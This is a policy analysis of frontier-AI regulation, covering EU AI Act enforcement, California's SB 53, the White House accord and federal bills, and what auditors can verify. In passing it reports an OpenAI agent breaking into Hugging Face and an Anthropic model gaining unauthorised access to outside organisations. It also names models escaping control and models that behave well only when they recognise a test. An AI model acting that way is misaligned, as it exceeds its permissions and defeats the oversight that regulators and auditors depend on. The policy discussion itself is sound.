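The AI Office receives more information than the public. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must submit a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used and what would invalidate its reasoning. The report must include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, unlike the builder of a reactor or an aircraft.

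The Code also requires outside evaluators. Developers must give them enough time and access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, 20 business days is an adequate minimum. The evaluators control the publication of their findings, within confidentiality limits. SaferAI had found that none of the twelve companies it rated promised evaluators this control. A developer may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, which could easily happen in such a small field. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

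The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office it can demand documents, test models itself and order corrections. It can also restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

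According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August and asked extra questions of developers whose models pose systemic risks. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates the requests a week later and reports that they went to more than 30 companies. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

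The hardest test so far concerns the summer's security incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties mainly concern models on the European market, while the OpenAI agent ran on a research model.

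The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 employees when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. They assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 developers, in which case 36 employees would mean two to seven evaluators per developer. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵-operation threshold within a few years unless the Commission narrowed the scope.

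A deeper problem is what the AI Office should compare a developer's conduct with. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the office enforces the rules against definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which test settles a question and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible without prescribing them.

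This describes the current system fairly but understates the AI Office's authority. Under the Code, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore find that a developer followed its own framework perfectly and still left too much risk. But it would need its own view of how much risk is too much, since neither the Act nor the Code provides one.

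### California: a figure for severity

California's law, *SB 53*, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of three things:

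- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same 50 deaths and $1 billion, so the law has at least changed what companies write. But a risk tolerance needs figures for both severity and probability, and the legal definition has one only for severity. For probability, it relies on the words "foreseeable and material". A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 60 deaths is foreseeable once somebody has calculated it, but lawyers could argue about whether it is material. The definition also only determines which dangers a company has to address in its framework, and doesn't prohibit them.

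California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, how they decide whether safeguards are adequate, and how they use outside assessors. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes.

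The reasoning behind the law is that companies know the most about their own models, while lawmakers don't yet know which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design and disclose their own risk management and gives public bodies some power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

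More than a year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide basic matters, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. The law holds companies to what they write in their frameworks, so its effect depends heavily on how much detail it requires.

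### When a vague framework is safer for the company

Suppose two developers mistakenly leave their bioweapons filters off for some conversations for eleven months. One had promised in its framework to filter every conversation, while the other had promised only "appropriate safeguards". California could fine the first developer. The second could reply that it had considered its safeguards appropriate, and the Attorney General would struggle to prove that it broke its framework.

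The law is meant to make companies disclose more, but it also gives them a reason to write less, and a lawyer would advise either company to do so in its next version. Some frameworks did become less specific around the time the laws took effect. xAI dropped its two numerical limits in June 2026, about a month before European enforcement began. The timing is consistent with the laws having caused the change but doesn't prove it. xAI may have found the limits inconvenient, and Anthropic attributed the weakening of its own policy to competition.

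SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate whether they comply with their framework. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

The ban on false statements works best against specific claims. If a company writes that its filters cover every conversation, one unfiltered conversation disproves the claim. A claim that risk is "acceptable" is much harder to disprove, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The Attorney General's best evidence would be an internal document in which the company's staff had called the risk unacceptable, so whistleblower protection matters more for vague frameworks than for precise ones.

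The following table shows the most that a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue might pay in fines for a 330-day lapse, if the authorities treated it as one continuing violation. It includes a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

| Rule | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
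| SB 53 | One violation | $1 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill | 330 × $250,000 | $82.5 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion |

A $1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue for a company of this size. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt it more, especially if it wants to sell shares. The European penalty is large enough to affect a company's decisions by itself. A vague framework also offers less protection from that penalty, because a company can break the Act without breaking its framework.

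### Washington: auditors first, standards later

The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026 several companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

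The auditors therefore arrive a month before the standards. They can use that month to learn how a company works, but they will have to compare anything they audit during it with the company's own framework. Even afterwards, a standard for internal controls may cover who approves a release and who keeps the records without limiting how much risk the approvers can accept.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. An industry can write good standards for itself, as a committee drawn largely from the aviation industry did with DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. But the FAA decides whether to accept DO-178C as a way to comply with the law, and nobody outside the companies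 would have that role in the planned body.

Its standards could acquire legal force indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices, and the European Code defines "best practice" as whatever developers of such models accept as working best. If the three leading companies agreed on a specific minimum, such as publishing pass marks before testing, regulators could hold everyone to it. But the companies could also agree on a weak minimum and cite it as the consensus.

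Congress is considering stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
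- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the practice in aviation and nuclear power, because an agency that must approve each model must also decide how much risk to accept, even if it never publishes a number. Officials learn about a company mostly from what it chooses to report, a separate weakness that the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would address. Hungary has proposed much the same for the EU, according to Martino Lena.

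A federal law could also change what California enforces. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, SB 53 lets a developer comply by meeting federal standards that the state has designated, until the Office of Emergency Services decides that those standards no longer meet the law's criteria.

### What an auditor can test

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts on AI and related risks. Between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce that risk, and 98% considered such audits technically feasible. Hardly anybody had tried such audits at the time, so these opinions are weak evidence that audits work.

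An audit's main advantage over a rating is access. SaferAI reads what a company has promised, whereas an auditor can examine logs, watch staff respond to an alert and interview the people who disagreed with a decision. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could have found that its bioweapon filters weren't running on conversations with contractors.

It might not have taken much work. If filters miss one conversation in 1,000, and an auditor checks 3,000 conversations at random, the chance of finding at least one unfiltered conversation is

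1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But this holds only if the sample comes from all conversations. If the company keeps its contractors' conversations in a separate system and the auditor samples only from the main one, the chance is zero, however large the sample. A competent auditor would therefore start with an independent record, such as the servers' total traffic, and check that the filter's logs account for all of it. Financial auditors do something similar when they look for debts missing from a company's books.

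An auditor could also solve part of the problem with keeping standards private. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, an auditor could have used dated records to check whether the company set its pass marks before it saw the results. The auditor could later check whether the next model faced the same pass marks, and OpenAI wouldn't have to publish the tests.

Auditors have no better method than developers for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead both. Auditors can check that a company followed its procedure for detecting hidden goals in a model, but they cannot confirm that the procedure would detect them.

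### Auditing against a vague standard

An audit compares conduct with a standard, so an auditor can conclude less when the standard is loosely worded. The commitments in this table are invented, except for the 30-minute rule, which resembles OpenAI's.

| Commitment | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| We apply appropriate filters | Filters exist, and the company considers them appropriate |
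| Filters run on every conversation | Whether any conversation went unfiltered, and for how long |
| We respond promptly to serious alerts | How long the responses took, but not whether they broke the rule |
| Staff pause the work within 30 minutes unless they establish that the alert was false | Which alerts missed the deadline |
| We release a model only if its risk is acceptable | Somebody with the authority to do so approved the risk |
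| We release a model only if it meets pass marks fixed before testing | Whether it met them, and whether anyone changed them afterwards |

An audit that finds no violations of the vague commitments could do harm by leading readers to think the model is safe, when the auditors have only confirmed that the company did what it thought appropriate. A company with loose rules would also get a clean report more easily than a careful competitor with strict ones, which is the same perverse incentive that SB 53 creates.

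Washington's arrangement adds another incentive, since each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for it. Listed companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but they don't write the accounting rules, and in the United States a public board inspects the auditors. Independent experts on frontier AI are also scarce. Singer and colleagues disclose that, of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the incident reports.

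An audit against a vague standard would still be useful if the auditor could publish facts as well as a verdict. For example, a finding that the median response to a serious alert took two hours would help a regulator whether or not it broke a rule. The AI Office could use it as evidence for its own judgement, and California's Attorney General could compare it with the company's public statements.

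Auditors could also publicly decline to give an opinion on a commitment that is too vague to test. Financial auditors sometimes do this when they lack sufficient evidence, and investors treat it as a warning. Vague phrases such as "acceptable risk" mostly protect companies under SB 53, but they would become a disadvantage if AI auditors responded this way.
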